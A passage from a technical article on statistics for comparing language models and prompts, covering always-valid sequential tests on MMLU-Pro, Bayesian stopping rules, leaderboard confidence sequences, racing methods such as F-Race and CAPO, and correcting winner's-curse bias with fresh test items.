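Kotawala applied a test of this kind to neighbouring models in the MMLU-Pro top ten. The test divides the initial wealth equally among 98 possible values of A's share of discordant wins, from 1% to 99%, excluding 50%. This is almost the same as the even spread above. In simulations based on two pairs of models, the false-positive rates were 3.5% and 4.3%. When a real gap existed, the test stopped after an average of 1.84 to 2.32 times as many items as a single test needs for 80% power.

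The always-valid test can still save many items when a benchmark is much bigger than the comparison requires. A single test of the second- and third-ranked models needs 778 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 items. At the same multiples, the always-valid test would stop after roughly 1,400 to 1,800, and nobody would have to guess the gap between the models beforehand.

According to Kotawala, the always-valid boundary multiplies the required number of items by 2.15 on MMLU-Pro. This raises the number of pairs that fall short of the 80% power standard from four of nine to five. On the older leaderboard, the count rises from 11 of 40 to 14. The extra MMLU-Pro pair is the models ranked fifth and sixth. Their gap has an ordinary p-value of about 0.00006, but Kotawala writes that their data do not cross the always-valid boundary.

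The published counts contradict that statement. The fifth-ranked model won 1,680 discordant items and the sixth won 1,454, a lead of 226/√3,134 = 4.04 standard errors. The factor of 2.15 corresponds to a boundary of about 3.3 standard errors. Calculating the boundary directly from the described bet gives about 3.7 for this many discordant items. The lead exceeds both, and the bettor's final wealth is about 79, well above the required 20. The order of the items doesn't affect this result, because final wealth depends only on the two counts.

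The pair misses the power standard because its requirement rises from 5,787 items to about 12,440, and the benchmark has only 12,032. A new sample of that size would have just under an 80% chance of crossing the boundary, but the existing sample did cross it. The pair ranked eighth and ninth does lose its significance under continuous monitoring. Its ordinary p-value is 0.008, but its final wealth is only 1.2. Continuous monitoring therefore leaves five pairs established and four open, including the eighth and ninth models.

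### Why the items must come in random order

A bet is fair only if, under the null hypothesis, the next discordant item is equally likely to favour A or B, whatever came before. Benchmark files often group questions by subject, which breaks this condition. Suppose A and B each win 27 discordant items over the whole benchmark, but A is better at law and the law questions come first. If A wins 14 of the first 16 discordant items, the bettor's wealth reaches 32 and the test rejects the null hypothesis in favour of A, although the models are tied overall. Group-sequential tests have the same weakness.

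Shuffling the items before the evaluation solves the problem. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) requires one random order for all models, drawn from a recorded seed before the first answer. The developer must not reshuffle after seeing results. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) notes that the evaluation framework Inspect can shuffle items but does not do so by default.

If the claim is only about the benchmark itself, the random order of the items is the only source of chance, and the odds have to change as items run out. After 240 items in the example, A leads by 15 wins. If the two models tie over all 300, B must win the remaining 60 by 15, an average difference of −0.25 per item. Khosravi and Huo set the odds from this average, so a bettor who backs A gains on any item where the difference is above −0.25. Evidence then accumulates faster towards the end of the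 benchmark, but this does not apply to claims about new questions. When questions share passages and the claim is about new passages, the bettor should shuffle whole passages and bet on the average difference in each.

Shuffling also avoids the wider intervals that come from monitoring each subject separately. Hait compares a single confidence sequence, on items drawn at random from the intended mix of subjects, with separate sequences for each subject that the analyst combines afterwards. With J equally weighted and otherwise similar subjects, the combined interval is at least √J times as wide for the same number of items. For MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, that factor is 3.7, and matching the single sequence's width would take about 14 times as many items. Separate sequences are worthwhile only if someone needs a guarantee for each subject or may change the weights later.

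In July 2026, Hsu and Shekhar tested whether choosing informative questions works better than choosing random ones for estimating a single model's accuracy. They used earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model would get right, then chose questions that should narrow the confidence sequence fastest. On some of their synthetic datasets, uniform sampling did better than the adaptive rules.

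Inaccurate predictions are part of the reason. An analyst who rarely picks certain questions must also give them a large weight when they do come up, to keep the average unbiased. The bettor must have wealth left after the worst such result, so the largest safe stake shrinks. In Hsu and Shekhar's formula, the upper limit on the stake is 1/(m + 1/(Nh)), where m is the accuracy being tested, N the number of questions and h the smallest probability of picking any question. Uniform sampling makes Nh equal to 1, so at an accuracy of 50% the limit is 0.67. If one question is ten times less likely to come up than under uniform sampling, the limit falls to 0.095, and wealth grows much more slowly. Some of their mixed rules therefore include a share of uniform sampling.

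### Do stopping rules matter to a Bayesian?

Many Bayesians don't think that checking the results partway through should change the conclusion. After 180 items, A has won 22 discordant items and B has won 10. With the flat prior from the section on sample size, the probability that A is better is about 98%. That calculation uses only the counts, so it gives the same answer whether the developer planned 180 items from the start or stopped there because A was ahead. These Bayesians see no reason why the developer's intentions should affect what we infer about the models from the answers.

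Frequentists reply that a rule such as "stop when the probability reaches 97.5%" is nearly the same as repeating a test at alpha 0.05. If the models are equally good, ten looks will lead the developer to declare one of them better about 19% of the time. Both sides are right, because they average over different sets of comparisons. The 19% applies when the true gap is always zero. If true gaps instead follow the prior, the favoured model is better in at least 97.5% of the comparisons that stop at 97.5%, however often the developer looks.

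The disagreement therefore depends on how often models differ only slightly. The flat prior assumes that half of all model pairs split their discordant items more unevenly than three to one. Models next to each other on a leaderboard are usually much closer than that, so the flat prior makes early leads look more convincing than they are. A prior concentrated near equality would reduce the problem.

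A Bayesian who gives exact equality some prior probability ends up with the same calculation as the betting game. The bettor's wealth under evenly spread stakes is also a Bayes factor, which measures how well the hypothesis that the models differ, with a flat prior, predicts the data relative to the hypothesis that they are equal. For the full 300 items, it is 3.4. Starting from even odds, there is still a 23% probability that A and B are equally good, even though the p-value is 0.014. By Ville's inequality, this Bayes factor reaches 20 in at most 5% of comparisons between equal models, no matter when the developer stops. A Bayesian stopping rule for discordant items can therefore also keep false positives within a frequentist's 5% limit.

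Another Bayesian approach stops when the estimate is precise enough, regardless of which model is ahead. Pilditch's optstop, a 2026 software package from the UK AI Security Institute, stops sampling when the 97% credible interval for a model's score is narrower than a chosen width. The default width in the reported tests is 5 points. A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability, given the prior. This rule tends to produce fewer false positives than stopping on a favourable gap, because the interval can be narrow whether the score is high or low.

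It still has a weakness near zero, where a run of failures quickly narrows the interval. A model that succeeds on 1% of dangerous tasks could then be mistaken for one that never succeeds. When estimated performance is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target.

Pilditch tested the package in nine settings, with about 200 questions and ten answers to each. Stopping early would have removed 57% to 97% of the planned answers and changed the scores by 0.6 points out of 100 on average, and by 2.2 at most. Much of this reduction was possible because each question had ten answers, so an evaluation with one answer per question has less to cut. The test used the early part of each run to predict the result of the same full run, so it measured the effect of stopping early, not the uncertainty about new questions.

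That uncertainty can remain large. If a model with 50% accuracy gets most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, a 97% interval for its accuracy on new questions will be about 14 points wide after 200 questions, however many times it answers each one, so the run can't reach the 5-point target. But optstop also stops when the interval has nearly stopped shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute's reason for this rule is that "the data has nothing more to tell us". That may be true of more answers to the same questions, but new questions would add information. Users should check which rule ended a run and report the width of the final interval.

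### Leaderboards that stay valid at every look

A leaderboard combines repeated looks with many comparisons. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 items and checked the ranking 200 times. They used Holm's correction for the number of pairs but did not correct for repeated looks. At least one false claim about a rank appeared in 30% of runs with exact McNemar tests and in 51% with approximate paired tests. With a single planned look, the rates were 3.3% and 3.6%, so repeated looking accounts for almost all the errors.

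Khosravi and Huo's method made a false claim in 1.6% of the runs. It plays a betting game for each ordered pair of models, dividing the money equally among stakes of 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50%. A valid correction for multiple pairs would be to require the wealth in each game to reach M(M − 1)/alpha, where M is the number of models, but that is 600 for six models at alpha = 0.05. They instead list every possible ordering of the models, including ties, which gives 13 orderings for three models and 545,835 for eight.

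If an ordering is true, all the bets against it are fair or unfavourable, and so is their average. The method discards the ordering once that average reaches 20. Averaging is safe even though all the bets use the same items, whereas multiplying them would require independence. The leaderboard then reports only claims that hold in every remaining ordering, for example that one model is better than another or that a model is in the top three. With probability at least 95%, every such claim is correct at every look. For larger leaderboards, a faster calculation avoids listing the orderings, but it may certify fewer claims.

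The method was tested by replaying published results for 395 language models in random order. Halfway through MMLU, it had established 50% of the true pairwise orderings among the twenty best models and 86% of those among all 395. Halfway through the smaller ARC-Challenge, it had established none among the top twenty. With one planned look halfway through, it did at least as well as the strongest single-look method on five of six benchmarks, so it lost little power at that point. At earlier looks, however, single-look methods establish more orderings.

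The method also lets the operator stop evaluating each model separately. Identifying the top three of the 395 models on MMLU took 6.2% of the answers in a full evaluation, because most models were far from third place and their evaluation could stop early. But the operator must fix the list of models at the start and cannot bring back a model after dropping it. Public leaderboards keep accepting new models, so they would need another correction for each new set of comparisons.

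## Racing: dropping weak candidates during the evaluation

Scoring 14 candidate prompts on all 300 items takes 4,200 answers, and many of those come from prompts that already looked poor after the first 30 items. Racing avoids some of this waste by scoring the candidates on batches of items and using a test after each batch to remove those that are clearly behind, so most of the data comes from the strong candidates.

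Birattari and colleagues set out the procedure that most races share:

1. Start with a fixed list of candidates and a random sequence of items.
2. Run every remaining candidate on the next item or batch, and add the results to its earlier scores.
3. Compare the candidates on everything they have answered so far, and drop those that the test finds worse.
4. Repeat until only one candidate (or a chosen number) remains or the budget runs out. If too many remain, keep those with the best averages.

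Races differ mainly in the third step.

### From Hoeffding races to irace

In Maron and Moore's Hoeffding races, each candidate has its own interval, and a candidate drops out once its interval lies entirely below the leader's. This rule doesn't use the fact that all candidates answered the same items. Moore and Lee's BRACE, also from 1994, compares candidates on shared items and uses Bayesian statistics instead of Hoeffding's bound. According to Zehle and colleagues, BRACE eliminates poor candidates much earlier.

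F-Race, from 2002, uses the Friedman test. If the test is significant, F-Race compares the current best candidate with each of the others and drops those that are significantly worse. Otherwise every candidate continues.

F-Race needs a list of candidates at the start, and a long list takes many runs even to begin. The irace package therefore runs a series of races. *Analyzing the Impact of Undersampling on the Benchmarking and Configuration* (Vermetten, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the cycle. irace draws random settings for an algorithm, gives each a few runs, and applies either a Friedman test or a t-test. It then adds runs and tests again until a handful of settings survive (five in this study). It picks new candidates for the next race close to these survivors. Under an optional rule, a new candidate can't displace a survivor of earlier races until it has proved better on at least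 as many items.

Some racing methods don't use a significance test. Successive halving ranks the candidates by average, keeps a fixed fraction from the top, gives them more runs, and repeats. The total number of runs is known in advance, but the method drops the same share of candidates whether those candidates are far behind or practically tied with the ones it keeps.

A race with a significance test can use its whole budget on two equally good candidates without ever separating them. Wurth and colleagues, who race optimization algorithms using Bayesian probabilities, stop comparing a pair and call it equivalent when the difference is too small to matter. They compare algorithms at several time limits and drop one only if another is probably better at every limit. They also give a version that needs less computation, which checks each limit separately but gives a weaker guarantee. With five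 limits and a required probability of 0.99 at each, the probability that the other algorithm is better at all five could be as low as 0.95.

### Comparisons of tests inside races

Birattari and colleagues tested F-Race against two races based on paired t-tests, one with no correction for multiple tests and one with the Bonferroni correction. The candidates were 256 settings of an ant-colony algorithm that looks for short round trips between cities. They ran every setting once on each of 400 problem instances, which took about 12 days of computing. They then simulated races by looking up the stored results in a new random order.

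Each of the 1,000 simulated races had a budget of 1,280 runs, enough to try all 256 settings on only five instances. Each winner was then tested on ten instances that its race had not used.

| Race | Candidates left at the end | Instances each had seen |
|---|---|---|
| **F-Race** | 7.9 | 77.9 |
| **t-test, no correction** | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| **t-test, Bonferroni** | 253.8 | 5 |

F-Race's winners were significantly better than those of both t-test races. They were not significantly different from the winners of a brute-force search that ran all 256 settings on as many instances as F-Race had reached. That search would have taken about 55 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for F-Race.

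The 1,000 races all reuse the same 400 instances and 256 settings, so they amount to one case study and do not show that ranks are generally better. Birattari and colleagues decline to claim that F-Race is generally superior, and they do not report how much shorter its round trips were.

Part of F-Race's advantage probably comes from how it estimates the standard error, not from its use of ranks. After five instances, a paired t-test has four degrees of freedom and requires a lead of 2.8 standard errors at alpha 0.05. F-Race estimates one standard error from all 256 candidates together, which gives about 1,000 degrees of freedom and a threshold of 1.96. Bonferroni's correction for 255 comparisons would raise the t-test's threshold to about 13 standard errors, which explains why the corrected race dropped only two or three candidates. With batches of 30 items, the uncorrected t-test's threshold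 is 2.05, so the difference from F-Race nearly disappears.

Twenty years later, Vermetten and colleagues got a different result. They took 33 good settings of CMA-ES, a randomized optimization algorithm, on each of 24 mathematical test functions, and treated each setting's average over 200 runs as its true performance. Then they simulated 1,000 races for each function and each number of initial runs, using a t-test, a Friedman test, two versions of successive halving, and a simple choice of the best average after the initial runs. Every kind of race was much more reliable than the simple choice, though the races also used more runs.

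No method was best on every function. The t-test did very well, but largely because it was slow to drop settings. It often failed to separate them and continued until it had used the full allowance of 10,000 runs, more than any other method with the same number of initial runs. The Friedman test did relatively poorly on some of the functions where irace had picked bad settings, possibly because the study evaluated settings by their averages, and a few very bad runs can make an average much worse without changing ranks much.

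The budgets explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. With 10,000 runs for 33 candidates, or about 300 each, even a test that is slow to drop candidates has enough data to reach a decision. With five runs per candidate, a slow test leaves many candidates and almost no evidence for choosing among them. Vermetten and colleagues also repeated each setting on the same problem, so there was no variation in difficulty for pairing to remove. Neither study used right-or-wrong scores, for which the Friedman test and the t-test give nearly the same results.

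### How CAPO races prompts

CAPO keeps a population of ten prompts. In each step, a language model merges randomly chosen pairs into four new prompts, then rewrites each new prompt. A prompt can include up to five worked examples, which CAPO adds or removes at random. All 14 prompts then race for the ten places in the next population.

CAPO evaluates the candidate prompts on the 300 development items in up to ten batches of 30. After each batch, it compares every pair of prompts with a paired t-test at alpha 0.2. It removes a prompt if enough other prompts are significantly better, and ends the race as soon as ten prompts remain. If more than ten remain after the last batch, it keeps the ten with the highest average scores. CAPO saves all scores, so it doesn't evaluate a surviving prompt on the same item twice.

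The paper's main text removes a prompt if more than ten rivals are significantly better, while its pseudocode removes a prompt if at least ten are. Only the pseudocode's rule allows a race to end early. A significantly better rival must have a higher average, so the prompt in eleventh place has at most ten such rivals. The main text's rule would therefore never remove it, and every race would run through all ten batches.

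The pseudocode also leaves some doubt about whether the t-test is one-sided, but it is one-sided in promptolution, a software library that Zehle and colleagues maintain. The function tests whether one prompt is better than another and compares the one-sided p-value with alpha. If two prompts are equally good, the test would therefore find a difference in one direction or the other about 40% of the time. After all 300 items, a prompt with the variance of A and B would have to trail by only 2.0 points for the test to find a difference, compared with 3.1 in a two-sided test.

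The racing code in promptolution's *Optimizers* removes a prompt once it has ten better rivals. It pools the individual item scores from all batches so far, so the test has 30 paired differences after the first batch and 60 after the second. If the code averaged each batch first, the second test would have only two observations. The paper's experiments ran on separately published code, but the paper's pseudocode matches the library on both points.

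The code subtracts the length penalty before testing. A prompt as long as the longest initial prompt loses five points, and shorter prompts lose proportionally less. On an easy task, the first batch can therefore eliminate prompts for their length alone. Suppose all 14 prompts get the same 30 answers right. Every comparison then favours the shorter prompt, with a p-value of practically zero. The four longest prompts each have at least ten shorter rivals, so all four are dropped and the race ends. This may have happened on COPA, a set of cause-and-effect questions on which one model already averaged 98% with the initial prompts.

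### What racing saved

Zehle and colleagues ran CAPO with three open models on five datasets, with a budget of 5 million input tokens per run. They measured the final prompts on 500 test items that the search had not used. CAPO beat three other prompt optimizers in 11 of the 15 model-dataset combinations. Its largest lead was on GSM8K's math problems, where Llama-3.3-70B reached 73.7% with CAPO and 51.9% with the next best method. Most of that lead came from the worked examples, since accuracy without them was 59.2%.

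Racing cut evaluations by 44% on average, compared with running every prompt on all ten batches. The saving ranged from 22% for Qwen2.5-32B on movie reviews to 59% for Llama on sentences labelled subjective or objective. Evaluations account for about 97% of the input tokens, so cost falls by nearly the same percentage.

When each step uses fewer tokens, the same token budget allows more steps. For Llama on AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic, Zehle and colleagues report over 70 steps with racing and roughly 19 without. The figure of 70 looks too high for an average run. They report that a step with racing uses about 100,000 tokens, so a budget of 5 million tokens would allow about 50 steps. Their count of evaluated prompts suggests about 45. Both estimates are still more than twice the number of steps without racing.

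The extra steps did not produce better prompts by the end. The table gives Llama's test accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Setting | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| **Default: alpha 0.2, fixed batch order** | 88.8 ± 0.8 | 73.7 ± 3.7 |
| **No racing** | 89.2 ± 0.4 | 75.0 ± 3.1 |
| **Alpha 0.05** | 89.2 ± 0.6 | 73.9 ± 2.2 |
| **Alpha 0.1** | 88.9 ± 0.6 | 74.9 ± 2.8 |
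| **Alpha 0.5** | 87.4 ± 2.4 | 75.9 ± 1.5 |
| **Batches in random order** | 89.6 ± 0.3 | 76.7 ± 1.8 |

CAPO did slightly better without racing on both datasets, but the differences were within one standard deviation, and each setting had only three runs. On GSM8K, the gap would have to be about 8 points to be significant, so racing could still cause a real loss or gain of several points. Racing helped more clearly early on: with it, CAPO needed far fewer tokens to find its first reasonably good prompts. A developer with a smaller token budget would therefore have more reason to race than one who can use all 5 million tokens.

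The choice of alpha made no detectable difference either. The paper's averages for alpha 0.1 and 0.2 don't match its scores for the two datasets. When recalculated, the average for 0.1 is the highest, at 81.9%, and the other three settings average between 81.3% and 81.7%. These results give no reason to prefer either 0.2 or the customary 0.05 over the other.

### What Hoeffding's bound would have done

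As calculated earlier, at alpha 0.2 and a single look, Hoeffding's bound requires a gap of 39 points to drop a candidate after CAPO's first batch and 12 points after all 300 items. On AG News, the best of Llama's initial instructions scored 88.6% on the test items and the average one scored 87.1%. With such small gaps, the bound would remove nothing, and every candidate would be evaluated on all 300 items.

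Racing would be slightly more useful on GSM8K, where worked examples raised accuracy by about 15 points. Hoeffding's bound needs 205 items to detect a gap of that size, so a prompt without examples would typically stay until the seventh batch. CAPO also requires ten better rivals before it removes a prompt, which could delay the removal further.

These figures still make the bound look better than it is, because they allow for only one comparison and one look. Suppose the developer wants the guarantee that a Hoeffding race can offer, an 80% chance that every interval for all 14 prompts is correct at all ten looks. Each interval then gets an error probability of 0.2/140, and two prompts' intervals separate only if their scores are about 70 points apart after the first batch and 22 after the last. CAPO would have saved almost nothing under such a rule, so Zehle and colleagues were right to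 reject it for their purpose.

### The case for a high alpha

Zehle and colleagues left their tests uncorrected to avoid dropping too few candidates. The Bonferroni race of 2002 is an extreme example of this problem, as it still had 254 of its 256 candidates when time ran out.

When a good prompt is dropped, the search loses only that prompt's lead over the best remaining one, which is often small, and can produce a similar prompt later. Keeping a weak prompt means generating more answers for it in every further batch, which is expensive. Zehle and colleagues estimated that one run of EvoPrompt, the earlier method on which they built CAPO, would cost about $34 with GPT-4.1 and $300 with Claude Opus 4 at the commercial prices they used.

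For example, suppose A and B are the only two prompts in a race and their true win rates match the 300-item table, so A is 6 points better. The developer tests once, after the first 30 items, using a one-sided t-test in each direction. If neither prompt is removed, the developer runs both on the other 270 items.

| Alpha | Drops B, the weaker prompt | Drops A, the better prompt | Keeps both |
|---|---|---|---|
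| **0.05** | 18% | 1% | 81% |
| **0.20** | 47% | 6% | 47% |

Each removal saves 270 answers. The higher alpha therefore saves about 90 more answers on average, but it also loses about 0.3 points of accuracy on average by wrongly dropping A. Those 90 answers are enough to test three new prompts on the first batch. This is worthwhile early in a search, when a new prompt may improve accuracy by several points. It is less worthwhile near the end, when new prompts rarely improve on the old ones, so a developer might reasonably lower alpha as the search goes on.

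Alpha can also be set too high. Zehle and colleagues plotted the population's average test score after each step and found that higher values of alpha allowed more steps, but led to slower progress on GSM8K and none on AG News. They attribute this to the removal of good prompts.

*HERO* (2026), a method that optimizes prompts for generating programs, separates the decision to stop testing from the decision to accept a prompt. In each round, it compares four new prompts with the current one on the same 50 examples, and can then use two more sets of 50 where they seem most useful. The threshold for stopping early is one standard error, equivalent to a one-sided alpha of about 0.16. A candidate replaces the current prompt only if its estimated improvement is also more than one point.

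That second threshold is still low. *HERO* sets a minimum variance of 0.02 per example, so the standard error on 50 examples is at least 2 points. A one-point improvement is therefore at most half a standard error, and some accepted prompts will be no better than their predecessors. *HERO* keeps every accepted prompt in an archive and chooses among them in a second race at the end, which gives it a chance to correct these mistakes.

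### Errors that happen together

CAPO's best protection against dropping a good prompt is supposed to be its requirement that several rivals test better. Zehle and colleagues write that dropping the best candidate by mistake is very unlikely, since it would take several false positives. Suppose 14 prompts are equally good, and each test has a 20% chance of wrongly finding a given prompt worse than a given rival. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least ten of a prompt's 13 rivals would be found better would be about 1 in 60,000.

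The 13 tests are far from independent, because they all use the same scores for the prompt being tested. If that prompt happens to do badly on the first 30 items, it falls behind all the other prompts at once. A rough calculation, assuming normal errors and 18% disagreement between every pair of prompts, gives the following chances of removal after the first batch.

| True accuracy compared with 13 equally good rivals | Chance of removal after 30 items |
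|---|---|
| **6 points lower** | 26% |
| **Equal** | 4.5% |
| **2 points higher** | 2% |
| **6 points higher** | 0.3% |

For the equally good prompts, the real chance is thousands of times higher than a calculation that assumes independence gives. Zehle and colleagues' conclusion mostly holds for a prompt that is far better than the rest, but a prompt with a small lead is less safe. In the first batch, the rule catches a prompt that is 6 points worse only 26% of the time, whereas a single comparison with a rival 6 points better would catch it 47% of the time.

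A race can test each prompt ten times, which adds to the risk, and CAPO does not correct for this. The order of the batches also causes a problem. By default, every race starts with the same 30 items so that it can reuse saved scores. Of two equally good prompts, the one that was luckier on those items therefore keeps its advantage in every later race. New prompts must also beat the survivors on the same items used to select them.

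Random order did slightly better on both datasets, though the differences in accuracy are within the noise of three runs. Zehle and colleagues suggest overfitting to the early batches as a possible reason. Random order takes more evaluations, since survivors must answer batches they have not yet seen, but those new answers also correct for a lucky start. The reasoning in favour of random order is stronger than the data, and it applies to any search that returns to the same items many times. irace's rule for protecting earlier survivors would prevent unlucky removals, but it would also protect candidates that survived by luck.

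### Confirming the winner on fresh items

A race picks the prompt with the best score, and that score is usually higher than the prompt's true accuracy. Suppose again that 14 prompts are equally good and that each pair disagrees on 18% of items. After 300 items, the top prompt's score will be about 3 points above its true accuracy on average, purely because the developer chose the highest of 14 scores. After 30 items, the excess will be about 9 points. CAPO can end a race after one batch, so some scores in its final population may rest on only 30 items.

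A whole search chooses among more prompts. CAPO evaluated about 190 in an average run with Llama on AG News. If 190 equally good prompts answered the same 300 items, the highest score would be nearly 5 points above that prompt's true accuracy.

Vermetten and colleagues saw this happen with optimization algorithms. They repeatedly picked the setting with the best average in a sample of runs, out of 33 settings, and checked it against the full set of 200 runs. Even with 50 runs per setting, the chosen one was sometimes 10% or more worse than the best available. On one function, every setting had occasional disastrous runs, and the winner was often one whose sample didn't include any. Statistical races reduced these losses but didn't eliminate them, and some of irace's choices were more than 20% worse than the best setting it had tried. They point out that the final winner's performance will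 be overestimated even if each comparison along the way is valid.

They would ideally draw new samples for every comparison but consider this too expensive. A solution that needs fewer samples is to let the search reuse its items and keep a separate set for a final test. That test involves one prompt chosen in advance and one planned look at the results, so its false-positive rate stays at the stated alpha, however many uncorrected tests led to the choice. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) makes the same separation. Its statistical analysis covers only a pair of prompts that the developer fixes before seeing an independent sample, and it evaluates the adaptive search as a whole on held-out items. Zehle and colleagues also report accuracy on separate test items, so selection during the search does not inflate CAPO's published scores.

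Suppose a race has chosen prompt A, and the developer currently uses prompt B. If the race used the 300 items in the table, the p-value of 0.014 is too small, because A's lead includes the luck that helped it win. If the items are new, the p-value is valid and the developer can switch to A. Running both prompts on 300 new items takes 600 answers. CAPO's average run with Llama on AG News used about 27,900, so this check would add roughly 2%.

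With 300 fresh items, a true 6-point improvement would be significant about 70% of the time. If the result is not significant and the developer tries the runner-up on the same items, and then the third candidate, the confirmation test becomes another race. Testing several finalists is fine if the developer names them beforehand and corrects for their number, but the winner's score will again be slightly too high.
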